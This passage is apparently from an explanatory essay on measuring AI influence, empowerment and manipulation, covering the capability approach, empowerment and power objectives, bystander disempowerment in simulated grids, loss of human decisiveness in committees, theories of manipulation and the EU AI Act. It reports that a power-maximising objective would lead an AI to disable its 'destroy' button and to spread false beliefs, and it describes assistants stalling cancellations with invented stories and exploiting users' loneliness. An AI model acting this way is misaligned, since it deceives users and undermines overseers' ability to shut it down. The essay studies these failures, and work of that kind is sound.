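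Sen gave the similar example of a disabled man who has resigned himself to his condition and takes pleasure in small things. A measure of happiness or fulfilled desires would not adequately show that he can't move about freely. Sen proposed looking at what the man is able to do instead. This works for physical movement but not for the subscriber, because the assistant left her able to cancel.

If we judged benefit by a more objective standard, such as health, weighting freedom by benefit could reward deception. Suppose an assistant falsely tells a smoker that a scan has found a shadow on his lung, and he quits and lives ten years longer. The assistant would get a high score for freedom because its lie improved his health. Some people might think the extra years justify the lie, but they don't make it a contribution to his freedom.

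Foster makes a related point about Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Society might have removed other careers from her options, a village chieftain might have pressured her, or an official might have chosen for her. Even if she would have picked the same job freely, we might judge the outcome differently once we know how it came about. A score based only on how well her life turned out wouldn't reflect that difference.

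### Minimum standards and life plans

London and Heidari's *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) presents a formal model of when AI systems benefit people, which tries to include both agency and well-being. It uses the capability approach, developed by Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's situations by what they are actually able to do and be. The model represents what a person can do and be separately from how much they value it.

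It starts with a person's resources x, her own characteristics c, and the conditions of her society s. She can use her resources in different ways, each represented by a function f. The result is a bundle b of things she does and is, which London and Heidari call functionings:

b = f(x; s, c)

For example, an older woman can read library books if she has the means to get to a library, can see and has learned to read, and lives somewhere with libraries that admit her. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all bundles she could reach by choosing among the resources and uses available to her.

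London and Heidari then pick out two groups of bundles within Q. Her *real freedom*, Q*, contains the bundles that keep her at or above a minimum level of every basic capability. The basic capabilities come from Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes bodily health, practical reason, relationships with others and control over one's environment. Her *maximal life plans*, M, are the bundles that no available alternative beats. One bundle beats another if it is at least as good for each of her goals and better for at least one. The model doesn't add the goals up, so a gain at work doesn't automatically make up for a loss at home.

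An interaction with an AI system has to meet two conditions to be morally permissible:

1. Q* must not become empty. She must still have at least one way to live above all the minimums.
2. For every plan that was in M beforehand, something at least as good for each of her goals must still be available.

Suppose a woman has two goals, her career and her family life, and three possible lives that she would rate (8, 3), (5, 6) and (4, 5) on those goals. Her maximal plans are (8, 3) and (5, 6), because (5, 6) is better than (4, 5) for both goals. Removing (4, 5) would satisfy the second condition. Removing (5, 6) would not, because (8, 3) is worse for her family life and (4, 5) is worse for both goals. If an assistant saved her enough time at work to turn (5, 6) into (6, 6) without changing the other two, London and Heidari would call that a meaningful benefit. An app that gave her ten new background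 colours would give her only a "weak" benefit unless decoration mattered to her life plans. This approach handles trivial options better than counting can.

The model also separates the cases that the influence count treated alike. It treats information as a resource, so the warning about the medicines gives the man something he can use to stay alive. London and Heidari classify lies like the one about the savings scheme as deception, which violates the second condition to the extent that it reduces someone's opportunity to pursue what matters to her. Silence leaves the man's resources unchanged, so it breaks neither condition, but it doesn't count as assistance either and no longer gets the best possible score.

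The model also gives contented people some protection. The minimum standards don't depend on what anyone wants, so a contented slave is still entitled to more control over his life. A person may choose to live below a minimum, for instance by working very long hours, as long as she has the real freedom not to. London and Heidari also distinguish a person's considered values (v) from the passing preferences she sometimes acts on (u). If the streaming assistant gets a woman to stay by exploiting a low mood, her satisfaction that evening doesn't show that staying fits her life plans.

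But the model treats v as fixed, and London and Heidari leave changes in it to later work. If the subscriber's change from 4 to 9 reflects a real change in her values after two months of messages, the model provides no way to choose between her old values and her new ones when judging whether the assistant benefited her. It therefore handles a sudden lapse better than the gradual influence that a long relationship with an assistant makes possible.

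It does explain what was wrong with lying to the smoker. London and Heidari describe a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards a downtown train when he meant to go uptown. His friend drags him off. They think this paternalism is justified because the friend knows what the man would choose if he were well informed, the man doesn't know a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled by the hand is a small burden compared with ending up on the wrong train. Stopping the whole train would not have been justified.

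A chat assistant will rarely meet the requirement that there be no time to explain, because it normally acts by telling people things. The assistant that lied to the smoker could have given him accurate information about his risks and let him decide. On London and Heidari's account, it should have, even if the lie was more likely to work.

Applying the model requires knowing a person's considered values, and London and Heidari expect people who act on her behalf to often be wrong about them. They offer the model as a shared vocabulary for AI developers and ethicists. They do not intend developers to turn it into code that checks compliance automatically, and they expect anyone who tries to face serious ethical and technical difficulties.

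### Describing influence and minimising it

Sen distinguished three questions that people often confuse: how much freedom someone has, how much that freedom matters to her well-being, and how it bears on what others ought to do. An influence count measures only part of the first and, used as a description, doesn't have to cover the other two. An auditor can report that the warning and the lie each shifted a decision by 0.8, then report separately that one man survived and the other lost his savings. Combining influence and outcome into one figure would hide that the two assistants had equal influence and used it very differently.

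Leaving out welfare becomes dangerous when developers use the count as the only objective in training. Suppose a thousand users tell an assistant that they are about to take the two medicines. If it warns them all, its summed influence is 800 and about 100 people take both. If it stays silent, its influence is zero and about 900 take both. Training that only minimised influence would favour silence. More data or a better optimiser wouldn't help, because silence is the best policy for that objective. Carroll and colleagues' strict definition of influence led to a similar result.

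Training a system only to maximise the number of options would go wrong in a different way. The system could raise its score by adding trivial options, such as more background colours, but not by helping people choose well among the options they already had.

A measure published as a description can also become a target. If a regulator fines the companies with the highest influence counts, their engineers have a reason to make assistants say less, and in particular to cut effective warnings, which add more to the count than ineffective ones. The regulator could exempt warnings that prevent serious harm, but it would then need to decide which harms are serious and how likely they were.

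## Can we measure what people are still able to do?

The influence count stays at zero when a company removes an option that nobody was about to use. Empowerment, a measure from artificial life and robotics research, detects such a loss. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 to measure how far an agent's actions can determine its future situation. Other researchers have since used it to train simulated assistants, and some have developed alternative measures of what people can still do, alone or in groups.

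### Two bits, then one

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated the world as a communication channel that takes in an action and puts out a later situation. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S is the state of the world afterwards. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits an onlooker would learn about the action by seeing the state. Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, so the formula uses the probabilities p(a) that maximize it.

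Suppose a subscriber's account page has four buttons (stay, pause, downgrade and cancel) and each reliably does what it says. If she pressed each with probability 1/4, the state of her account would show which one she pressed, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the company locks two buttons, two outcomes remain and she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If it locks a third, she has 0 bits. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the capacity as essentially the number of different next states, and it is zero when every action leads to the same state.

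Unreliable buttons also reduce empowerment. If she has two buttons and each has the other's effect one time in ten, her empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. A second button that does the same thing as the first adds nothing, so cancelling online, by phone and by letter count as one option without a separate rule about overlap. Somebody still has to decide which features of the future to record. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* builds this choice into the definition as a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future the agent seeks to control. If the sensor records only whether the plan is active, pausing and cancelling may look the same.

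The survey *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that the measure concerns what an agent could do, not what it does. The contented subscriber therefore loses empowerment when the company deletes her cancel button, even if she would never have pressed it. She loses just as much if a storm takes the page offline, whereas Carter's measure counts only what other people make impossible.

### Seven useless switches

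The idea of acting to increase the number of choices is older than the formula. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) traces it to a maxim of Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics. The maxim's main attraction is that an assistant following it on someone else's behalf doesn't have to guess what that person wants.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, recount how research on human empowerment developed. In 2017, Christoph Salge and Polani proposed a replacement for Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics that included keeping human empowerment high. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues added human empowerment to an assistant's training reward. They approximated it by the variety of states a person could end up in, which is easier to compute than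 empowerment itself. Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues used a similar approximation two years later, and in 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues developed a version for larger problems.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then prove that an assistant can maximise a person's empowerment while leaving her unable to achieve anything she wants. In their example, the person has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and the assistant chooses between two interfaces. The first lets her reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible histories and an empowerment of log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. The second blocks all four goals and gives her seven switches. At each step she can flip one switch or do nothing, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories and an empowerment of 9 bits, so an assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the second interface.

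This is the same problem as with the ten background colours, and adding more switches or steps can make the gap arbitrarily large. Choosing a sensor that ignores the switches would solve it, but the designer would then have to know which parts of the world matter to people. Empowerment was appealing because it didn't require that knowledge.

Empowerment also doesn't depend on whether the button labels are right. Suppose the company rewires the account page so that "cancel" pauses the plan and "pause" cancels it. The state of the account still shows which button the subscriber pressed, so the capacity is unchanged, but anyone who trusts the labels gets the wrong result. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues made this point about scrambling the keys of an assistive device. People who use a device daily will learn the new keys, but a customer who cancels once has no time to learn that the buttons are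 swapped.

### Counting goals instead of outcomes

The natural repair is to ask how well a person could reach each goal she might have. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start with C(g), the probability that she would reach goal g if she pursued it, and define her power as

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum covers every possible goal on a list. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a power of log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in total, can reach any given outcome at most half the time, so her power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

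The probabilities come from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is about 20 times as likely to pick the item she wants as each other item. She will then pick wrongly more often as the menu gets longer.

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the one she wants | Power, with ζ = 2 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.6 bits | 2.0 bits |
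| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits | 6.6 bits |

Power peaks at about 19 items, and a menu of 100 leaves her slightly worse off than a menu of four. Empowerment keeps rising because it doesn't account for her mistakes.

The behavioural model also makes the measure sensitive to some lies. On Carter's view, and by the capacity formula, the customer whom Llama stalled with an invented account review kept every option. But if the story made 40 in 100 customers who want to cancel give up, C(cancel) would be 0.6, and power would fall from 1 bit to log₂(1 + 0.36) = 0.44 bits. This seems an advantage over measures that assume people know which options they have.

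Trivial options remain a problem. The 2026 successor paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives the formula from a set of axioms, one of which requires power in unrelated parts of life to add up. If the list of goals includes every combination of ten decorative on/off settings, someone who can set them without error gains 10 bits, while the choice between staying and cancelling adds 1 bit. Leaving the decorative settings off the list fixes this but requires another judgement about what matters.

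Heitzig and Potham want an AI system to base its decisions on the power of everyone it affects, so they need to combine each person's power into one score. They use −Σ 2^(−power), which gives extra weight to people with little power. Two people with 1 bit each score −(½ + ½) = −1. If the system takes away one person's only bit, that person's term becomes −1, and the total is below −1 however much power the other person gains. A gain to someone who already has a choice therefore can't compensate for taking away another person's only choice.

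They tested the objective in a small simulated grid, where a locked door stood between a person and a green square she was trying to reach. The robot didn't know about the square and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is a proof of concept, and because the grid had only one person in it, the experiment didn't test the protection for the least powerful.

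The objective also gives the system a motive to protect itself. Destroying an assistant that people rely on removes its help permanently, so Heitzig and Potham expect such a system usually to disable a "destroy" button but leave a "pause" button working. They also expect it to spread false beliefs about what other people will do when true beliefs would lead to a worse outcome. For example, suppose everyone in a town would save water during a drought if they thought their neighbours were saving it. An assistant could tell each household that the rest had already cut back. If the lie worked, the reservoir would last, everyone could do more, and the assistant's score would rise. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. Someone concerned about manipulation would object that the score does not count the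 deception itself as a wrong. As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the system's own model predicts.

### The person in the hallway

Much of the earlier work on assistants that empower people considered one person at a time. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander. In its simulated grids, an assistant helps a user while another person pursues her own goal. Both people earn a reward for reaching a star, in some grids after touching a key, and both can stand on the star at once, so they aren't competing for it. The assistant isn't told either person's goal. It estimates how much the user could influence the future, assuming she moves at random, and learns to increase that estimate.

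In one grid, the user started trapped in a corner behind the assistant and a box. The assistant learned to push the box aside, which freed the user but blocked the hallway the bystander needed. It left the box there, although the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped out of the way without touching the box. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four time steps, and it did so more and more often during training, although its objective didn't include the bystander. Yang and colleagues got the same kind of result in all four example grids and with four ways of estimating the user's influence or choices.

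They then moved the key and the goal around the hallway grid to make 110 versions. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway itself. The 96% rate can't be generalized, because the walls, the boxes and the starting positions never changed, and the researchers had designed the layout with a bottleneck. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a later preprint that found the effect in 27–56% of procedurally generated environments.

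Adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's in the assistant's objective mostly solved the problem. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward than before. The summed objective also requires the assistant to know what every bystander could do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic in a crowd.

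A scheduling assistant could do something similar by holding every free appointment at a clinic until its user chose one. The user could pick any of them, but other patients couldn't book until she had decided. An auditor who measured only the user's options would give the assistant a good score.

### Who can still win a vote?

A person can keep all her private options and still lose her share in the decisions people make together. In a model from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux measure this using social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. A group within a committee or a state is decisive if its members can together settle an outcome. A decisive group is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. Their three metrics are how decisive groups are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

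Suppose a committee of five people decides by majority. Any three members can settle a vote, so there are ten minimal groups, all entirely human. AI systems then take over two of the seats.

| Members of the minimal group | Five humans | Three humans, two AI systems | Two humans, three AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| AI systems only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

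Humans still hold most of the seats in the middle column, but all three must agree to decide without an AI system's vote. The number of minimal groups and their size are the same in every column, so only the third metric changes. The first two seats given to AI systems eliminate nine of the ten all-human groups, and the third eliminates the last one and gives the AI systems a majority.

Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. Another route is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the committee shrank to three humans, any two could decide, so there would be three minimal groups. The remaining route is agenda control, in which an AI system shapes which proposals reach the people who vote. If an assistant drafted every proposal for the original committee, the table would still list all ten human groups, but they would be choosing only among the assistant's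 proposals.

In the model's end state, a single minimal group is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as the point of irreversibility, and recommend that organisations track how close they are to it and check whether they could restore human decision-making. An auditor also has to look at who is in the group, because the number of groups isn't enough to identify a loss to AI. For example, if five people must agree unanimously, the only minimal group is all five of them.

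### When the wants change

Suppose the three remaining humans on the committee come to trust the AI systems and vote as they advise. The humans can still outvote the AI systems whenever they like, so no entry in the table changes. The same thing can happen to one person whose assistant does exactly what she asks.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argued that AI systems aligned with human intent would tend to reduce people's agency, meaning their capacity to control their present and future goals. Agency in this sense requires being able to predict what one's actions will do and to change the world by acting. Safety researchers often describe a safe system as one that follows human intent. An optimiser that has to satisfy someone's intentions can change the world to fit them, or change the intentions to something easier to satisfy. They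 expected that changing the intentions would eventually become the simpler solution, even for a system that neither seeks power nor aims to weaken anyone.

Their definition of an agency-preserving interaction is therefore based on how the interaction will affect the person's future agency. It separates that effect from the benefit she gets, so that a gain in satisfaction can't hide a loss of control. The system should treat that loss as a separate penalty.

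To show how the loss could occur, Mitelut and colleagues simulated people who received recommendations from truthful, non-coercive AI agents. The agents used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts an estimate a little after each new result. Chance biases in what the agents learned could grow and narrow the range of things people did. When the agents could also affect people's values, those values changed drastically, even though the agents' influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The researchers tentatively proposed a hard limit on how far a system may influence people's values.

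A simple example helps explain that result. Suppose ordinary events push a woman's liking for evenings out up or down by 0.1 at random each day, and an assistant always pushes it down by 0.01. Random pushes partly cancel, so after n days their typical total is 0.1 × √n, while the assistant's total is 0.01 × n. The two are equal after 100 days. After 900 days, the assistant has moved her by 9 and everything else by about 3. This assumes that the assistant never changes direction and that her values never drift back by themselves. We would have to study real people to learn whether their values behave this way, since a simulation can't settle it.

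Other parts of the proposal are more doubtful. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that a system which predicts a person's choices with, say, more than 30% accuracy could count as pre-empting her agency. That test would also imply that a barista who knows her regulars' orders pre-empts their agency. They also think AI systems, not people, will increasingly have to judge what preserves human agency. Their reason is that a person whose wants have changed is badly placed to notice, but this would make the system the authority on what someone really wants, which is what Berlin feared.

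Measures of a person's options can't detect a change in which options she tends to choose. Suppose a subscriber starts out equally likely to press any of four buttons, and after a year with an assistant she presses "stay" 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The entropy of her choices, a measure of how varied they are, falls from 2 bits to 0.24. Her empowerment is still 2 bits, because the formula uses whichever probabilities give the highest figure instead of her actual ones. "Effective empowerment", which some researchers use, keeps the actual probabilities, so it would also fall to 0.24 bits. But it would be just as low for a subscriber who had thought it over and stayed because she liked her plan.

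Heitzig and Potham's measure deliberately counts the goals a person could pursue, regardless of which ones she actually has. The benefit is that a system gains nothing directly by talking people into goals that are easy to satisfy, which is the incentive Mitelut and colleagues worried about. But the measure doesn't penalize this persuasion either, because the subscriber's power stays the same as long as she could still cancel if she wanted to.

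Logs of what users asked for don't solve this. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose monitoring assistants by comparing how often people achieve the goal they were pursuing with how often they would by chance. The success rate has the same weakness as the sum Pettit attributed to Hobbes, because it rises when an assistant persuades customers who want to cancel to stay, even if the company still stalls everyone who tries to leave. If an auditor gives staying and cancelling equal weight, as the researchers' theorem assumes, the persuasion no longer raises the company's score, but the score still doesn't detect it.

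Influence counts and option measures therefore fail in opposite cases. The table compares them for a subscriber who begins with 1 bit because they have two options, to stay or cancel.

| What happens | Influence (distance) | Change in empowerment | Change in Heitzig and Potham's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company deletes the cancel button of a woman who was certain to stay | 0 | −1 bit | −1 bit |
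| An invented review makes 40% of determined cancellers give up | 0.4 | 0 | −0.56 bits |
| Two months of messages turn her against her friends' invitations, and her chance of cancelling falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| She learns that the service is about to add the films she has been waiting for, with the same effect | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A company can also use one method to make the other less noticeable. If it deleted the button while customers had a 0.9 chance of cancelling, about 90 in every 100 would look for it and complain, compared with about 10 if it sent two months of messages first.

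An auditor who reported both kinds of measure would catch the deleted button and the invented review. But the last two rows would still look identical, even though the assistant played on the woman's loneliness in one and told her something true that she wanted to know in the other.

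## Which kinds of influence are manipulation?

One assistant turned a subscriber against her friends' invitations, and another told her about films she had been waiting for. Both changed her chance of cancelling by the same amount. If only one of them manipulated her, the difference must be in how they changed her mind. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and from coercion, which forces her to act. They disagree about what else is true of manipulation.

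In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle describes a man called Irving who wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to convince her with reasons. Irving could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, nag her, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement or threaten to sulk. People call all of these manipulation, and a chat assistant could attempt any of them. But they have no obvious common feature, which makes it hard to count instances of manipulation.

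### Getting round a person's reason

Subliminal advertising, as people imagine it, is the clearest case of influence that bypasses reason. A message to drink a certain cola flashes by too fast for a viewer to notice, and she buys one without thinking. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work this well. If manipulation has to bypass a person's reasoning entirely, the imagined version counts, but none of Irving's tactics do, because Tonya still thinks about her choice.

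Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum give a less demanding definition. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition works well for framing effects. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive it than if she says that 10% die, and a patient can easily miss how the wording affects the choice. But the definition handles nagging badly, because a teenager who asks for a new phone forty times isn't hiding anything, and the parent who gives in knows why.

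Radim Belohrad thinks the intention must be hidden, rather than the influence, and says that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from the real ones. His account fits a sales assistant ordered to make its pitch read like neutral advice, but the teenager is still a counterexample.

Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". If he is right, measures of options will miss it. We still need a criterion for which ways of reaching a decision are perverted. If every non-rational influence counts as manipulation, then so does showing graphic pictures of smoking's effects to people who already know the risks. So does dressing up for a job interview, since one good suit is weak evidence of what an applicant is like day to day.

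Defenders of the surgeon sometimes point out that she has to present the figures one way or the other. Noggle replies with the example of a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers, and who uses this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The man had to bump into some people, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival off the train.

### Tricks, pressure and indifference

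In 1996 Noggle proposed that manipulation is a kind of trickery. A belief ought to be true, an emotion ought to suit the situation, and attention ought to go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of one of these standards. This account covers Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless suspicion, and the assistant that made friendly invitations seem tiring. It is harder to apply to emotional blackmail. If Irving truthfully says he will sulk for a week unless Tonya does what he wants, she believes nothing false, and wanting to avoid a miserable week is fairly sensible.

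Supporters of the trickery view also disagree about whose standards apply. For Noggle in 1996, manipulators try to instil something they regard as faulty, whereas Jason Hanna asks whether it is actually faulty. Suppose a company's staff sincerely believe that television cures loneliness and have their AI assistant tell customers so. They aren't manipulating anyone on Noggle's version, but they may be on Hanna's. Hanna's version is easier to apply to software, because it is hard to say what a language model regards as a bad reason.

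Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King understand manipulation as pressure. They describe a patient whose doctor will clearly be upset if he refuses a drug. He isn't convinced he should take it, and he could refuse without overwhelming difficulty, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. Nagging and sulking work similarly. But Iago manipulates Othello with lies rather than pressure, so most people who hold this view claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating.

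Even that may be too broad. If a half-price offer really ends on Friday, mentioning the deadline puts some pressure on a customer, but she would want to know about it. Joel Rudinow counts pressure as manipulation only if it plays on a weakness that the manipulator thinks will stop the target from resisting. His full definition covers either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. It includes most of Irving's tactics but doesn't explain why we should think of them as one thing.

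Noggle more recently argues that both kinds of manipulation work by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets a person to act against her own better judgement, as when a customer who still thinks she should cancel gives in to the fifth offer. This account fits the customer well but is less convincing for Tonya, who may judge, correctly, that her plan isn't worth a week of sulking. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work. He thinks manipulation is a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and not being open, with no sharp boundary.

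In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk accepts that the trickery view survives counterexamples that seriously weakened the hidden-influence and bypassing views, but he thinks it fails where it matters most. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his own view is that someone manipulates a person if he influences her without caring whether his method reveals reasons for her to do what he wants.

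Klenk's account applies well to software because it doesn't require anyone to have intended a trick. An algorithm that tries thousands of notifications and keeps whichever sell the most subscriptions selects them without regard to whether they give people good reasons. The account works less well when the most effective message happens to give a good reason. Suppose a pharmacy chain tests forty warnings about two medicines that are fatal together, and adopts whichever one stops the most people without asking why it works. If the winner is a plain statement that the combination kills, it gives readers exactly the reason they need. Klenk's account still seems to count this as manipulation, because the chain chose the warning only for its effect.

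### Software without plain intentions

It isn't clear that a language model plots as Iago does, but people who manipulate don't always plot either. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and makes them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough for manipulation that a person aims to get her way and is reckless about how she does it.

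*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes incentive, intent, covertness and harm as features of manipulation that researchers might test for in a system whose designers never meant it to manipulate.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what. If the diagram shows that a recommender's choice of posts affects a user's mood, and that her mood affects the clicks that earn reward, the recommender has an incentive to change her mood. But it may be unclear what to include in the diagram, since people can disagree about how to separate a user's beliefs from her preferences. An incentive also doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because a poorly trained recommender may never learn that anger gets clicks. And a language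 model may copy manipulative dialogue from novels even if training never rewarded it for its effect on readers.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They aren't claiming that it has a mind, and they hold its designers responsible either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an action as intended if the system took it, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its goals better. To apply this test, a researcher needs to know what the system expects and values, which is hard to determine for a language model.

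A more practical test is to change which tactics work and see whether the system adapts. Suppose an assistant keeps customers by mentioning loneliness. An auditor could test it on simulated customers who leave when it mentions loneliness but stay when it tells a joke. If the assistant switches to jokes once it has had a chance to learn this, it was probably trying to keep customers. If it keeps mentioning loneliness, it may only have picked up a habit.

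Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. The obvious test is to ask her, but she may be wrong about how the system works, as even its designers can be. She may also say yes because people tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests. Researchers also have to decide what she must be unaware of. For example, a subscriber may know that she is talking to software and that the company wants her to keep subscribing, but not that the assistant picked a particular sentence because it works on people who say they are tired.

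To test for harm, we compare how well off someone is with how well off she would otherwise have been. This requires a baseline, as measuring influence does, and also a value judgement. Countries that make organ donation the default get many more registrations, partly because changing the default takes effort. Some people would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say that sidestepping people's deliberation is harmful even for a good cause. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid the value judgement, but it would also mean that a program that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning manipulates its pupils.

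Carroll and colleagues consider a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent, though they don't adopt it or any other. It counts covert, harmful behaviour as manipulation if the system had an incentive to perform it. They find this somewhat too lax, because it would include behaviour that a system might perform once by accident while trying actions at random during training. Requiring intent would exclude such accidents, but there is no agreed way to measure intent.

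They do think covertness is probably necessary. They say a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. This leaves no room for open manipulation. A parent who resentfully buys her child a phone after the fortieth request would count as coerced, which seems too strong.

### Does manipulation take away freedom to act?

Carter asks whether each of Stoppino's forms of manipulation makes anything impossible for its target. Informational manipulation includes lying, suppressing information and supplying too much of it. It usually removes no options, as with the invented account review, but withholding know-how does remove them, as with the 200-digit code. Carter therefore counts withholding know-how as preclusion instead of an exercise of power.

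Knowing how to do something can depend on knowing plain facts. A passenger may not know how to get from a to b unless she knows that the right train is the one that terminates at c.

Carter also judges psychological manipulation by whether it removes options. Most of it, including the emotive use of flags and anthems, does not, but brainwashing can. If brainwashing gives someone a phobia so strong that she can't do something, it makes her unfree to do it, and psychotherapy that removes the phobia restores that freedom. Stoppino classed brainwashing as an exercise of power, but Carter reclassifies it as preclusion because the victim could no longer have done otherwise.

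In situational manipulation, the manipulator works through other people and conceals doing so. The effect on freedom depends on what those people then do. In Carter's example of indirect power, a politician forces an employer to threaten to fire a worker unless he supports the politician in an election. The worker can no longer both withhold his support and spend next month's wages, so he is less free. If the politician had forced the employer to persuade the worker instead, the employer might have been less free, but the worker would not have been.

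Expected preclusion would therefore register the phobia and the threat to the worker, but not the anthems. Sarah Buss goes further, arguing that manipulation doesn't undermine autonomy either, since the victim still makes her own choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives what seems a good reply: false information makes it harder for people to achieve the ends they have chosen for themselves.

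### What European law bans

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI systems, and Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, dates the start of the ban to 2 February 2025. The wording of Article 5(1)(a), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, comes down to four conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
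2. The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Condition 3 uses the same comparison as the influence count, but the result is a yes or no instead of a probability. Condition 4 requires actual or likely harm. The false guarantee that cost a man his life savings would probably meet all four conditions. The lie that got a smoker to quit would fail condition 4 if it only helped him, even though it was deceptive and changed his decision. A lie that keeps a subscriber paying for one more month probably fails condition 4 too, because a month's fee is hardly significant harm.

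The law is less clear about intent. Condition 2 covers effects as well as objectives, so the distortion does not have to be intentional, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. But the word "purposefully" in condition 1 suggests some kind of aim.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are non-binding. According to the law firm Freshfields, they describe purposefully manipulative techniques as those designed to influence, alter or control a person's behaviour, or that "objectively aim" to do so. That phrase appears to let a regulator judge the aim from what the system does, regardless of what its makers intended.

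Read literally, the article requires only subliminal techniques to be covert. The Commission counts a technique as subliminal if the person isn't aware of the influence, how it works or its effects, as with an image hidden inside a picture. But the Future of Privacy Forum describes the whole provision as aimed at AI that subtly manipulates people without their noticing. The article doesn't mention training incentives, though evidence that a company rewarded its system for keeping customers might help establish the system's objective.

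### One true message, many verdicts

Manipulation doesn't require a false statement. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane and tells him about recent plane crashes, all of which really happened.

Suppose a travel website's assistant does the same. A man asks for the best way to get to a wedding, and the assistant replies that three passenger planes have crashed since June. It doesn't mention the millions of flights that landed safely. The website earns more from rail tickets and trained the assistant to sell them, but doesn't tell visitors this. Compared with the baseline, a neutral list of trains and flights, the message raises his chance of taking the train from 0.3 to 0.7. He takes the train, which costs $40 more than flying and arrives five hours later, but still in good time for the wedding.

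| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Influence count, with a threshold of 0.05 | One influence action | The distance is 0.4 |
| Carter's expected preclusion | No change | He can still fly |
| Skipping reason altogether | Not manipulation | He read the message and thought about it |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Probably manipulation | He couldn't easily tell why the assistant brought up the crashes |
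| Trickery (Hanna's version) | Manipulation | He is now more afraid than the risk warrants |
| Pressure | Not manipulation | Nobody penalises him for flying |
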